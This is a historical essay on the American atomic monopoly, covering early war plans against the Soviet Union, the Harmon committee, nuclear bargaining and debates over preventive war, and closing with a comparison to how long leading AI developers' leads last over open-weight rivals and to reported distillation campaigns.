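The crews might not have found their targets either. By 1947 the air force had a list of more than 5,000 possible targets, about 4,000 of them Soviet industrial sites. Much of the information was out of date, and some of the places were impossible to locate. Interviewers tried to fill the gaps by questioning former soldiers in Germany, Austria and Japan who had fought the Soviets. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949.

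Nobody knew how many bombers would get through. In 1947 air force planners estimated that destroying 49 targets would take 100 bombs, then doubled the number to allow for losing up to half on the way. Fighters lacked the range to escort the bombers, so the planners relied on darkness, bad weather and decoys. Under one of their plans, crews would fly past the point of no return, then bail out or ditch.

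### Plans that began with a retreat

Starting in 1946, the staff of the Joint Chiefs wrote a series of plans for war with the Soviet Union. The table compares the number of bombs they wanted with the number that existed, based on Battle and on Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012).

| Plan | Atomic bombs wanted | Atomic bombs in stock | Main bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First joint plan, 1946 | 196 on 20 cities | 9 | Britain, Italy, India, China |
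| Pincher, 1946 | No settled number | 9 | Britain, Egypt, India |
| Broiler, 1947 | 34 on 24 cities, with repeats if needed | 13 | Overseas bases, with some one-way flights |
| Halfmoon, 1948 | At least 70 | 50 | Britain, Egypt, Okinawa |
| Trojan, early 1949 | 133 or 147 on 70 cities | Between 50 and 170 | Overseas bases, and the United States for the new B-36 |
| Offtackle, late 1949 | 220 on 104 cities in the first stage | 170 in 1949, 299 in 1950 | Britain, Alaska, the United States |

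The early planners asked for so many bombs because they did not know the size of the stockpile. The secrecy that kept Stalin from counting American bombs also kept American officers from counting them. Broiler's authors assumed that they would have at least 100. Trojan was the first plan that the stockpile could supply, and it probably could not do so until a few months before the monopoly ended. (The magazine gives 133 bombs for Trojan and Battle gives 147.)

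In all of these plans, the bombers would attack Soviet industry, especially oil, while the Soviet army advanced. Pincher listed 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from Soviet satellites against 17 Western ones. The planners expected to lose most of the continent and hoped to hold on in Italy or Spain. Under Halfmoon, Western troops would retreat to the Rhine and then probably leave by sea, as the British had at Dunkirk in 1940. The bombing would begin about 15 days after the Soviet attack. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1947-1949* (Condit 1996) sums up the strategy as conceding the initial loss of both Western Europe and East Asia.

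Offtackle was more explicit about what would follow. According to Holloway, it forecast that the West would be left in the position of 1942 and 1943, holding Britain and North Africa while it bombed the enemy and built up an army. Campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945 would then decide the war. Soviet planners seem to have imagined much the same war, in which American bombing failed to defeat them and their army drove the West out of Europe.

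The planners may have been too pessimistic about the land war. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in 1982 that Western estimates had overestimated the Soviet army, because many of its divisions were far below full strength. If he is right, the West might have lost less territory in a 1948 war than the Joint Chiefs feared. But Western forces were also weak, and any president deciding on war at the time would have had only the pessimistic estimates.

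All these plans assumed that the Soviet Union would attack first. If the United States had started the war, it could have chosen the date, assembled the bombs beforehand and flown them to Britain. This would have removed much of the 45-day delay and might have caught Soviet air defences unprepared. But a first strike would not have stopped the Soviet army from marching west, and the British government would have had to let the United States use its airfields for a surprise attack that exposed British cities to reprisals.

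### What the Harmon committee concluded

In October 1948 James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, asked the Joint Chiefs what the atomic offensive would do to the Soviet war effort. A committee of six officers, two from each service, answered on 12 May 1949, the day the Berlin blockade ended. Its chairman was Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the air force. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, considered the first phase of Trojan, in which bombers would attack 70 cities in about 30 days. They reached these conclusions:

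- Industry: the Soviet Union would lose 30 to 40 percent of its industrial capacity. Oil refining would suffer severely, and aviation fuel would quickly become critically short. The losses would not be permanent unless further attacks prevented repairs.
- People: up to 2.7 million would die and another 4 million would be casualties, out of 28 million in the target cities.
- Will to fight: the bombing would not by itself make the government surrender or seriously weaken its control. Most people would resent the United States more and be more willing to fight.
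- The army: its ability to advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East "would not be seriously impaired". Shortages of fuel and equipment would weaken it later.

The damage estimate assumed that the air force would put every bomb on target, and Harmon's committee had orders not to consider whether it could. In March 1949 the Joint Chiefs' intelligence committee had already found that the available intelligence did not support an air force study's prediction of a 50 percent loss of industry. It also found that so little was known about Soviet air defences that they might be stronger than the air force thought. The Joint Chiefs, however, commented that Harmon's overall figure understated the damage to oil and other carefully chosen industries, and that so much destruction in so short a time would delay repairs.

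The finding about the will to fight rests on weaker evidence. Harmon's committee read studies of the Soviet population and interviewed people with relevant experience, and admitted that the subject was "abstruse and controversial". The Joint Chiefs thought the committee's conclusions were probably the best available but should count only as informed opinion. The Second World War supports the finding, since the Soviet Union had just lost about ten times as many people as the committee expected the bombs to kill, and had not surrendered. Japan's acceptance of the Allied terms five days after Nagasaki is evidence against it, but Japan had already lost its navy and most of its large cities, and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it. In 1949 the Soviet Union would have been winning on land.

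Despite all this, the committee wanted the United States to use its bombs early in any war. Nothing else could do so much damage so quickly, and it thought the bombing would greatly reduce casualties among the other forces. But the officers were describing a weapon that would be very useful in a long war, not one that could win a short war, as advocates of preventive war needed.

They also needed to stop the Soviet atomic programme, and Trojan was not designed to do this. The annexes to Harmon's study cover oil, steel, rubber, chemicals, aircraft, machine tools, electricity and railways, but not atomic plants. American analysts had traced calcium to the uranium works at Elektrostal, but in mid-1949 they still did not know whether the main Soviet reactor used graphite or heavy water, so they probably did not know where it was. A raid on Moscow might have destroyed Kurchatov's laboratory, but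 the reactor making plutonium for the first bomb was in the Urals and could have kept running unless a crew hit it by luck.

### The case for a longer campaign

Someone who believed in air power could answer that Harmon had studied only the first month. Trojan had a second phase, in which bombers would continue with both atomic and conventional weapons. Broiler had likewise assumed that if the first attack did not stop Soviet industry, the United States could repeat it. The Soviet Union could not effectively bomb American plants, so the stockpile would grow throughout the war. The United States built 264 bombs in 1950, twice as many as Trojan needed. Meanwhile, Soviet tanks and aircraft would run out of fuel. On this view, the Soviet Union might still have to surrender in the second winter of the war, even if it held Paris in the first.

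This is a serious argument, and Offtackle partly supports it, since it predicted that the West would win in the end. But the argument depends on several conditions, and having enough bombs was the easiest to meet.

The bombers had to survive repeated raids. In February 1950 a Defense Department weapons evaluation group estimated that the Strategic Air Command would lose half its force by day or a third by night. Offtackle required more than 600 bombers. If they flew three full-strength raids by night and lost a third each time, 178 would be left. The planners hoped to draw replacements from 1,800 stored B-29s, but mechanics were using some of those for parts. The group also found that the command could support only a third of the flights in the plan, and only if it had priority for transport aircraft.

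The United States also needed its bases in Britain to survive. In August 1949 the Joint Chiefs' intelligence committee estimated that the Soviet Union could send 150 heavy and 1,000 light bombers against Britain in the first ten days of a war, according to Condit. The British airfields had no integrated air defence. If Britain had fallen or made peace, the United States would have lost its best bases just as its supply of bombs was growing.

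The fuel shortage also had to come in time. Harmon's committee thought that this depended mainly on how much fuel the Soviet Union had stored, but it had little reliable information about those stocks. The Soviet army was expected to try to seize the oil of the Middle East early in the war. The bombing also had to do damage faster than the Soviet Union could repair it. The Soviet Union had moved whole factories east in 1941 and rebuilt its war production after losing much of its territory, which is a reason to doubt that repairs would have been slow. But it had not been under atomic attack then, and it had received American aid.

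A long preventive war would also have given Soviet scientists more time to build a bomb. If the war had begun in the summer of 1948, their first production reactor would have been running from about the start. Bombing might have delayed them by cutting electricity, rail transport and supplies of ore. If it had not stopped them, the Soviet Union could have tested a bomb before the war ended.

The United States might well have won such a war, especially if it had started in 1949 with 170 bombs. But it would have been another world war, with Western Europe occupied and then fought over again. The earlier calculation of when striking first makes sense assumed that a war now would do 10 units of harm and a later one 100. A war on the scale that Offtackle projected would do harm much closer to 100 units, which weakens the case for starting it.

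### Byrnes and Molotov in London

The bomb could not win a quick war, but it might still have been useful in bargaining if it frightened the other side enough. Secretary of State James Byrnes had an early chance to test this when the American, British, Soviet, French and Chinese foreign ministers met in London on 11 September 1945 to discuss the peace treaties. That same day, Stimson warned Truman against negotiating with the bomb ostentatiously "on our hip". At a reception, Byrnes told Molotov that if he did not stop stalling, "I am going to pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". Byrnes was joking, but Molotov understood the point and made dismissive jokes of his own about the bomb.

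*The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov, 1999) quotes many of the instructions that Stalin cabled to Molotov. The main dispute was over Romania and Bulgaria. The Americans and British refused to discuss peace treaties with them until their pro-Soviet governments became more representative. On 12 September Stalin told Molotov to "stand firm and make no concessions to the Allies on Rumania". The next day he wrote that Molotov should not be afraid if the meeting ended without decisions on the main issues. He also told Molotov to demand a trusteeship over Tripolitania, part of the former Italian colony of Libya, which would have given the Soviet Union a foothold in the Mediterranean.

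Neither side gave way, so the Americans did not get new governments in Romania and Bulgaria, and the Soviets did not get Tripolitania. Pechatnov thinks Stalin saw toughness as the best way to devalue America's "atomic ace". This is plausible, but the arguments in the cables from the first week rest on Romanian politics and earlier American promises, not on the bomb. Stalin regarded control of Eastern Europe as vital and already had troops there, so he might have been just as stubborn if the Manhattan Project had failed.

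The evidence from December 1945 is clearer. In a cable on the 9th, Stalin described his policy as one of "tenacity and steadfastness". Holloway explains that Stalin expected the United States to use the bomb to put pressure on him, and feared that any compromise would look like weakness and invite more pressure. Stalin had also ordered the crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August, so he was refusing to show fear while working to end the American monopoly. Holloway concludes that the bomb made Soviet leaders more cautious about war but less willing to compromise, whereas Byrnes had hoped it would make them more willing.

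Soviet troops may have been more useful in bargaining than American bombs. Schnabel writes that the Soviet Union used the threat of military action to coerce its neighbours and make Western governments yield on important political issues. The Soviet army was already in the disputed countries. Byrnes could not have used an atomic bomb to take Romania from Stalin without killing the Romanians he wanted to help.

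### Bombers for Berlin

The United States used the bomb in diplomacy most openly in July 1948, when Truman sent B-29s, the type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, to Europe during the Berlin blockade. American Foreign Relations says the three squadrons sent to Britain "may have been modified" to carry atomic bombs. Holloway says they were not, which fits the small number of modified bombers the air force had. The planes sent to Europe carried no atomic bombs either, since by his account the United States sent none abroad between 1945 and April 1951.

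The blockade continued for another ten months, so if Truman meant the bombers to end it, they failed. Holloway thinks he meant them as a signal that the United States would defend Western Europe, with atomic weapons if necessary. Soviet forces did not attack Western Europe or shoot down the transport aircraft supplying Berlin, so the signal may have worked. But even without the bombers in Britain, Stalin had good reasons not to start a war with the United States, and he may have expected the airlift to fail on its own.

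Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with atomic bombs, but in September 1948 he endorsed a policy paper saying that the country must be ready to use them "promptly and effectively". The bomb gave American leaders the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe, which they did in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. In March 1949, Churchill claimed that without the American deterrent, Europe would already have been communist and London under bombardment. He could not have known this, but the bomb was better suited to deterring an attack than to the purpose Byrnes had tried, because a Soviet leader could heed a warning not to invade France by doing nothing, without admitting that he had ever considered an invasion.

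Wainstein asks whether the Soviet government knew how few bombs the United States had and how weak its bomber force was. Knowing this would have made the threat less frightening. If the Soviets did not know, the secrecy that annoyed Senator McMahon was probably more useful to American diplomats than the bombs were, though it could not have helped for long once a war began.

### What other nuclear threats suggest

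Two crises are too few to show whether nuclear weapons help in bargaining. In "Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail" (2013), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001. All were demands for action, the kind of threat that Schelling called compellence. Threats from states with nuclear weapons were no more likely to succeed than threats from states without them.

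Sechser and Fuhrmann give two reasons, and both fit Romania in 1945. A threat works better if the state making it could seize what it wants, and nuclear weapons are little use for taking territory. A threat also works better if carrying it out would do little harm to the state that made it, but using nuclear weapons to win a dispute would greatly damage a state's reputation and alliances.

Matthew Kroenig reached a different result in "Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve", published the same year. He studied 52 pairings of opposing states in crises between nuclear powers and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to prevail. This is evidence that the size of an arsenal can matter, but he did not test what a monopoly can achieve, because both sides had nuclear weapons in every case. The historian Francis Gavin objected to the statistical approach itself, because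 it gives minor disputes the same weight as a few confrontations, such as those over Berlin, that shaped the whole Cold War.

Counts of threats also leave out any concession that a weaker state makes before anyone threatens it, and nuclear states may win many of their disputes this way. Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for this selection and still found no advantage, but no adjustment can fully recover concessions that nobody recorded. Such concessions are hard to find during the American monopoly. Between 1945 and 1948, when Stalin had most to fear from American bombs, he kept his hold on Eastern Europe, rejected Baruch's plan and blockaded Berlin.

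None of this shows that Russell's ultimatum would have failed, because Truman never issued one. A public demand with a date and a threat of war would have been much stronger than a joke at a reception or a few squadrons of ordinary bombers. But Russell had counted on Stalin to give way visibly, and the record suggests that Stalin would have tried hard not to.

### More bombs, less time

The United States had its longest lead when it had the fewest bombs. The table gives rough estimates of how much Soviet industry it could have destroyed in each year. They assume that the air force sent every bomb it had and lost 35 percent on the way, the highest loss rate that planners expected in 1946. They also assume that damage was proportional to the number of bombs that reached their targets, based on Harmon's estimate that 133 would destroy 30 to 40 percent of industry.

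| Middle of | Time left before the Soviet test | Bombs | Bombs reaching their targets | Share of Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 38 months | 9 | 6 | 1 to 2 percent |
| 1947 | 26 months | 13 | 8 | 2 to 3 percent |
| 1948 | 14 months | 50 | 33 | 7 to 10 percent |
| 1949 | 2 months | 170 | 111 | 25 to 33 percent |

The figures for the early years are probably somewhat too low, because the air force would have attacked the most valuable targets first. But they also leave out the shortage of modified bombers and trained crews, which would have reduced the number of attacks. Even if the true figure for 1947 was three times as high, the United States could not have crippled the Soviet economy that year. In 1949 it could have done very serious damage, but by then the Soviet Union was about to have a bomb.

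American leaders could have shortened this delay by making bombs a higher priority in 1945, though the supply of fissile material would have limited how quickly they could build them. But to have a large stockpile by 1947, they would have had to start preparing for war with the Soviet Union while most of them still thought of it as an ally. Once they began to fear a war, they needed another year or more to build the weapons for it.

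Mistaken intelligence estimates made the problem worse. In July 1948, an official who believed the CIA's estimate of when the Soviets would have a bomb had good reason to wait for a larger American stockpile. If the official had known the real date, he would have had to choose between attacking with about 50 bombs and giving up the idea.

An ultimatum depended less on the number of bombs, because it needed only to convince Stalin. The best time to threaten him might have been 1946, when Hiroshima was recent and he could not be sure how many bombs the Americans had. But Russell later said that nobody should make a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called, and that summer Truman had nine bombs with which to carry out a threat.

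## Whether the feared war came

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a general war in the 42 years between the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949 and the Soviet Union's dissolution in December 1991. Advocates of striking first had thought that waiting would lead to a worse war. Unless they were right, the United States had little reason to start a preventive war, even with enough bombs to win. They were right that a general war would become far more destructive, and American and Chinese troops were fighting each other in Korea within 15 months of the Soviet test.

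### The hydrogen bomb and rearmament

The Soviet test revived American interest in the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to ignite a much larger fusion reaction. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build one. Most of them hoped that American restraint would set an example. But on 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the work would go ahead.

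The United States exploded its first full-scale thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952, with a yield equal to 10 million tons of TNT. In 1954 it tested a device more than 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. By Holloway's account, the Soviet Union tested an intermediate type in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The second American lead therefore lasted three years at most, a year less than the first.

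Truman also ordered more fissile material in the autumn of 1949, in October 1950 and in January 1952. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994) reports that the last order called for 50 percent more plutonium and 150 percent more uranium-235. The American stockpile grew from about 100 bombs at the end of 1948 to more than 1,000 at the end of 1952. Two of the three orders came after the Korean War began, so the Soviet test was not the only cause of this rearmament.

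American war planners now made it their first priority to destroy the Soviet forces that could deliver atomic bombs. In the 1950s each side could reduce the damage to itself by striking first, so each had a reason to attack if it thought the other was about to. The end of the monopoly created a danger of pre-emptive war.

### Stalin, Kim and Korea

The end of the monopoly may also have helped cause the Korean War. Burr writes that the Soviet bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korean leader Kim Il Sung's plan to invade the South. He cites Evgueni Bajanov, who studied the Soviet records and concluded that Stalin had become "more confident of the Communist bloc's strength".

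Holloway concludes that the Chinese revolution mattered more than the Soviet bomb in Stalin's decision to support Kim Il Sung's attack on South Korea, and the dates support this. On 24 September 1949, almost four weeks after the first Soviet nuclear test, the Politburo told Kim not to attack. Stalin did not offer to help him until 30 January 1950. Between those dates, the Soviet Union produced enough plutonium for only two more bombs, while Mao Zedong's communists completed their victory in China. When Kim visited Moscow that spring, Stalin told him that the Chinese could now pay more attention to Korea.

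The Soviet bomb still had some influence. The historian Kathryn Weathersby, in "Should We Fear This?" (2002), quotes a Soviet summary of the talks with Kim, according to which Stalin said that the Americans were inclined not to interfere and that the Soviet bomb strengthened this inclination. The bomb also affected China's decision to enter the war that autumn. Chinese leaders who favoured intervention argued that their alliance with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union would deter the Americans from using atomic weapons.

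The Korean War was not the war that the Crossroads board or General Anderson had feared. Stalin kept his ground troops out, Truman did not use atomic bombs, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union attacked the other's territory. But the war killed some two to three million people, and a supporter of early action could fairly attribute some of those deaths to waiting.

### A window that kept closing

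The United States remained far ahead after August 1949. That October, air force intelligence estimated that Soviet Tu-4 bombers could already carry atomic bombs to the American Northwest and return. But even at the end of 1951, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs. By 1962 the United States had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and 203 intercontinental missiles, compared with about 3,300 weapons and 36 missiles for the Soviet Union.

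This lead explains why Americans kept discussing preventive war after the monopoly ended. In "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that concern about the changing nuclear balance strongly influenced American policy between 1949 and 1954. A wasting asset is one that loses value over time. In his account, American leaders were cautious in Korea in late 1950 because they felt too weak to risk a general war. By 1953 rearmament had given them a large advantage, but they expected to lose it once the Soviet Union had enough hydrogen bombs to devastate American cities.

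In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to John Foster Dulles, his Secretary of State, that an endless nuclear competition might drive the country to war or dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, leaders would have to consider whether their "duty to future generations" required them to start a war at the best moment. The next year a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested considering whether to provoke a war before the Soviet thermonuclear force became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army Chief of Staff, objected that this was contrary to American principles. Eisenhower also decided against preventive war, and told a press conference that year that there were "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else" against it. At the end of the year he approved a policy paper that formally rejected the idea.

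Trachtenberg shows that senior people took preventive war more seriously than their public statements suggested, but not that the government came close to starting one. His evidence also shows a weakness in the argument for acting before it is too late, because the deadline kept moving. In 1948 it was the first Soviet bomb. In *NSC 68* it was 1954, when the Soviet Union might be able to cripple American retaliation, and by 1954 it was the arrival of a large Soviet hydrogen-bomb force. Any country whose lead is shrinking can find another such deadline. The Soviet Union reached rough parity in long-range missiles around 1970, and still no general war followed.

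### What 42 years of survival can show

If von Neumann really thought that war was inevitable, he was wrong, at least about the period before 1991. But most advocates' arguments required only a substantial risk of war. The absence of war does not show that the risk was small, because an event with a 30 percent chance usually does not happen.

An invented example shows how much the peaceful outcome should change someone's estimate of the danger. Suppose someone in 1949 thought the chance of a general war over the whole period was equally likely to be 10 percent or 60 percent, which gives an overall estimate of 35 percent. Peace had a 90 percent chance in the first case and a 40 percent chance in the second. After seeing peace, they should put the probability of the first case at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69 percent. Their estimate of how great the danger had been then falls to about 25 percent,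 which is still above two of the three thresholds in the earlier example of when a strike is worthwhile.

If the chance of war had been 10 percent every year, the chance of avoiding it for forty-two years would have been only about 1 percent (0.9⁴²). With an annual risk of 3 percent, it would have been about 28 percent. The long peace therefore makes a very high annual risk hard to believe, but it does not rule out a risk that most people would consider intolerable.

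The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 suggests that the risk was substantial. Khrushchev had secretly sent missiles and tactical nuclear weapons to Cuba, and he told his colleagues that if the Americans attacked the island, Soviet forces would respond and a "big war" could follow. Fidel Castro urged him to be ready to strike the United States first if it invaded. President Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen later reported that Kennedy had put the chance of war at between one in three and even. Kennedy was guessing under great strain, but if even the lower figure was right, this one crisis carried more risk than 13 years at 3 percent a year.

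There were other close calls. During the same crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported several American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false.

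Near misses are hard to count as evidence because each includes both a failure and whatever kept it from becoming a war. Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the alarm if he had passed it on. Khrushchev rejected Castro's suggestion and explained how terrible a nuclear war would be. Holloway thinks that by the mid-1950s leaders on both sides understood this and knew their opponents did too, which restrained them even when they had a military incentive to strike first. But a leader's good sense gives little protection against a mistaken warning or a submarine captain who has lost contact with Moscow.

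Advocates of preventive war had mainly warned that Soviet leaders would choose to attack, but the worst moments after 1949 involved miscalculation and accident. The difference matters for policy because governments can reduce the risk of accidental war without starting a war themselves, through better communications, more reliable warning systems and tighter control of weapons.

Historians also disagree about whether nuclear weapons kept the peace. Njolstad describes four positions: that the weapons were necessary for peace, that they were irrelevant to it, that they helped but at a serious risk of disaster, and that nobody can answer the question. If they were necessary, the Soviet bomb may have made a general war less likely, the opposite of what advocates of preventive action assumed. The third position fits the Cuban missile crisis best. Nuclear weapons caused that crisis, since Khrushchev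 sent the missiles largely to make up for the American lead, but fear of nuclear war also helped to end it.

### The decision not to attack China's programme

In the early 1960s the United States again had to decide whether to stop a hostile communist government, this time China's, from getting the bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that the Kennedy administration considered this more seriously than its officials later admitted. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security assistant, told the CIA's director that the President thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable".

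In April the Joint Chiefs listed ways to pressure China, ranging from propaganda and sabotage to a blockade, conventional bombing and a single tactical nuclear strike. They were doubtful about using force to make China sign a test ban, because China might sign and then violate the treaty. Kennedy hoped for Soviet help, but when his envoy, Averell Harriman, raised the matter in July, Khrushchev was not interested and said that the bomb would make China more restrained. In September a visiting general from Taiwan, Chiang Ching-kuo, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach a site as distant as Baotou without being shot down.

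The first detailed study of an attack was the work of Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, who finished it in April 1964. Johnson saw one large advantage, which was that destroying the Chinese plants would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But he thought the disadvantages were greater:

- American intelligence might not have found all the important plants.
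- An attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt its programme underground with stronger air defences.
- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.
- An unprovoked attack would do serious political damage to the United States.

Johnson had also concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power in Asia. He thought China's leaders would have good reason to stay cautious, since American weapons could easily reach China and China could not strike back at the United States. George Rathjens, an official at the American disarmament agency, later objected that the United States would be hurt far more by losing two or three of its largest cities than China would be by losing two or three of its own. He also thought Johnson had given too little weight to how an attack on China would affect other countries' nuclear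 plans.

On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that it was better to let China test than to attack it unprovoked, and he accepted their advice. They left open joint action with Moscow, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that he took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October, less than three weeks before the presidential election, which had given Johnson another reason to avoid a war.

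The test showed how badly an attack might have gone. American analysts had assumed that China would use plutonium, and believed that Baotou had a reactor to make it. But Baotou made uranium compounds and reactor fuel, and the bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Lanzhou had produced its first satisfactory material in January, but Robert Johnson, relying on American intelligence, thought that the plant might never be finished. In August the CIA still did not expect a test before the end of the year. American analysts had made a similar mistake in 1949, when they found evidence of Soviet heavy water and missed the graphite reactor.

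Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack on China would have done far more harm than good. China did not become more aggressive towards its neighbours, and President Nixon soon sought better relations with it. But they are judging from a single outcome, as anyone judging the Soviet case must. Waiting also helped nuclear weapons spread, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974, partly because of China, and Pakistan then pursued a bomb because of India. An attack on China was still easier to justify than one on the Soviet Union had been, because China could not overrun Western Europe in reply, yet the United States decided against it.

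### Attacks on other nuclear programmes

The Chinese decision was fairly typical. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes several governments that considered attacking a nuclear programme but did not.

| Government | Possible target | When | What weighed against an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | South Africa's Y Plant | 1970s | Washington would not help |
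| India | Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta | 1982, 1984 and 1986–87 | Fear of international condemnation, among other reasons |
| United States | North Korean nuclear plants | 1994 | The military cost, and then a diplomatic agreement |

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. In statistical tests, states were more likely to do so if they had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policies conflicted. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

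For violent conflict, the estimated effect in the statistical model was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Other researchers reran the original code on the original data and got the same result. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is not. The list of cases may also be incomplete, because governments often keep abandoned plans secret, and rerunning the same data cannot reveal missing cases.

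The finding about deterrence is hard to reconcile with the individual cases, in which American officials worried about the consequences of attacking China and North Korea, and Indian officials worried about condemnation. The finding and the cases can both be right, because the governments that worry most about retaliation often face the enemies they most want to disarm. A statistical test on so few cases can also easily miss an effect that decided one of them.

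Peacetime attacks on nuclear facilities were rare. In January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Their count excludes American missile strikes on Iraq in the 1990s. Israel and the United States bombed nuclear facilities in Iran in June 2025. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2024), which also counts sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations, finds that such operations became more common between 1942 and 2023. Other governments usually responded only with words.

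In 16 cases between 1942 and 2007, peacetime attacks on nuclear programs caused modest delays, while wartime attacks did worse because the attackers often missed their targets or did not know where to find them. Attacks worked best long before a country was close to having a bomb, when they were also hardest to justify. Even an accurate attack could make the country more determined to build one. An article published by Harvard's Belfer Center argues that Israel's 1981 strike led Iraq to pursue nuclear weapons much more seriously, and that Iraq was close to being able to make them when the Gulf War interrupted its work in 1991.

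These cases are only a rough guide to what would have happened if the United States had attacked the Soviet Union. *Unfair fights*, a statistical study of conflicts over nuclear programmes, finds that preventive conflict is most likely when a dominant power faces a rival that is rising but still weak in conventional forces. Iraq and Syria fit that description, but the Soviet Union of 1948 had an army that American planners expected to overrun most of Western Europe.

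## What the episode shows about leads in AI

Like American officials in 1948, an AI developer that believes it is ahead has to make plans that depend on how soon a rival will catch up. The developer has better evidence than they did, because rivals sell access to their models or put them on the internet, where anyone can test them. Nobody in Washington could inspect a Soviet reactor. But a rival's best model may be unreleased.

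### How large the lead is now

A trained model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn a question into an answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish their weights. Most measurements of the current lead compare these open-weight models with the best proprietary ones.

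*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) identifies, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored as high on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same measure.

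The 93-day figure depends partly on when Raschka measured it. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

Other measurements use different tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index and averages the gap since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only computer security, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind are open models?* uses nine benchmarks with public questions and eight with secret ones.

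| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Secret benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

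The difference between the last two rows suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because their developers train on similar questions. A leader could therefore choose evidence for a lead of three months or of ten. The sources also disagree on the trend. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lead was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at release, further than either of Moonshot's two latest models.

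These figures only approximate the lead window. Developers use their models internally before releasing them, so the leader's head start may be longer than these figures. But the comparison leaves out OpenAI and Google, which are probably Anthropic's closest rivals. The United States may be several months ahead of China even if no American company is more than a few weeks ahead of the next.

### Ideas and files travel faster than plutonium

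One AI developer's success shows the others what will work, just as Hiroshima showed other governments that an atomic bomb was worth attempting. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which showed that a model could solve much harder problems if its developers trained it to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users, but 130 days later DeepSeek published R1, which worked on the same principle.

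The two technologies differ much more in what a thief can steal. Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a description of the bomb about four years before the Soviet Union had the plutonium to make one. Someone who copied the weights of a leading model would have the finished product and would need only enough chips to run it, far fewer than were needed to train it.

Most of the public cases involve imitation instead. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. This is a normal way to make a smaller, cheaper version of one's own model, but a competitor can also use it to imitate that model.

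- In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of putting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its Claude models.
- In September Anthropic named seven Chinese developers. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that one campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges, over nine times the February total.
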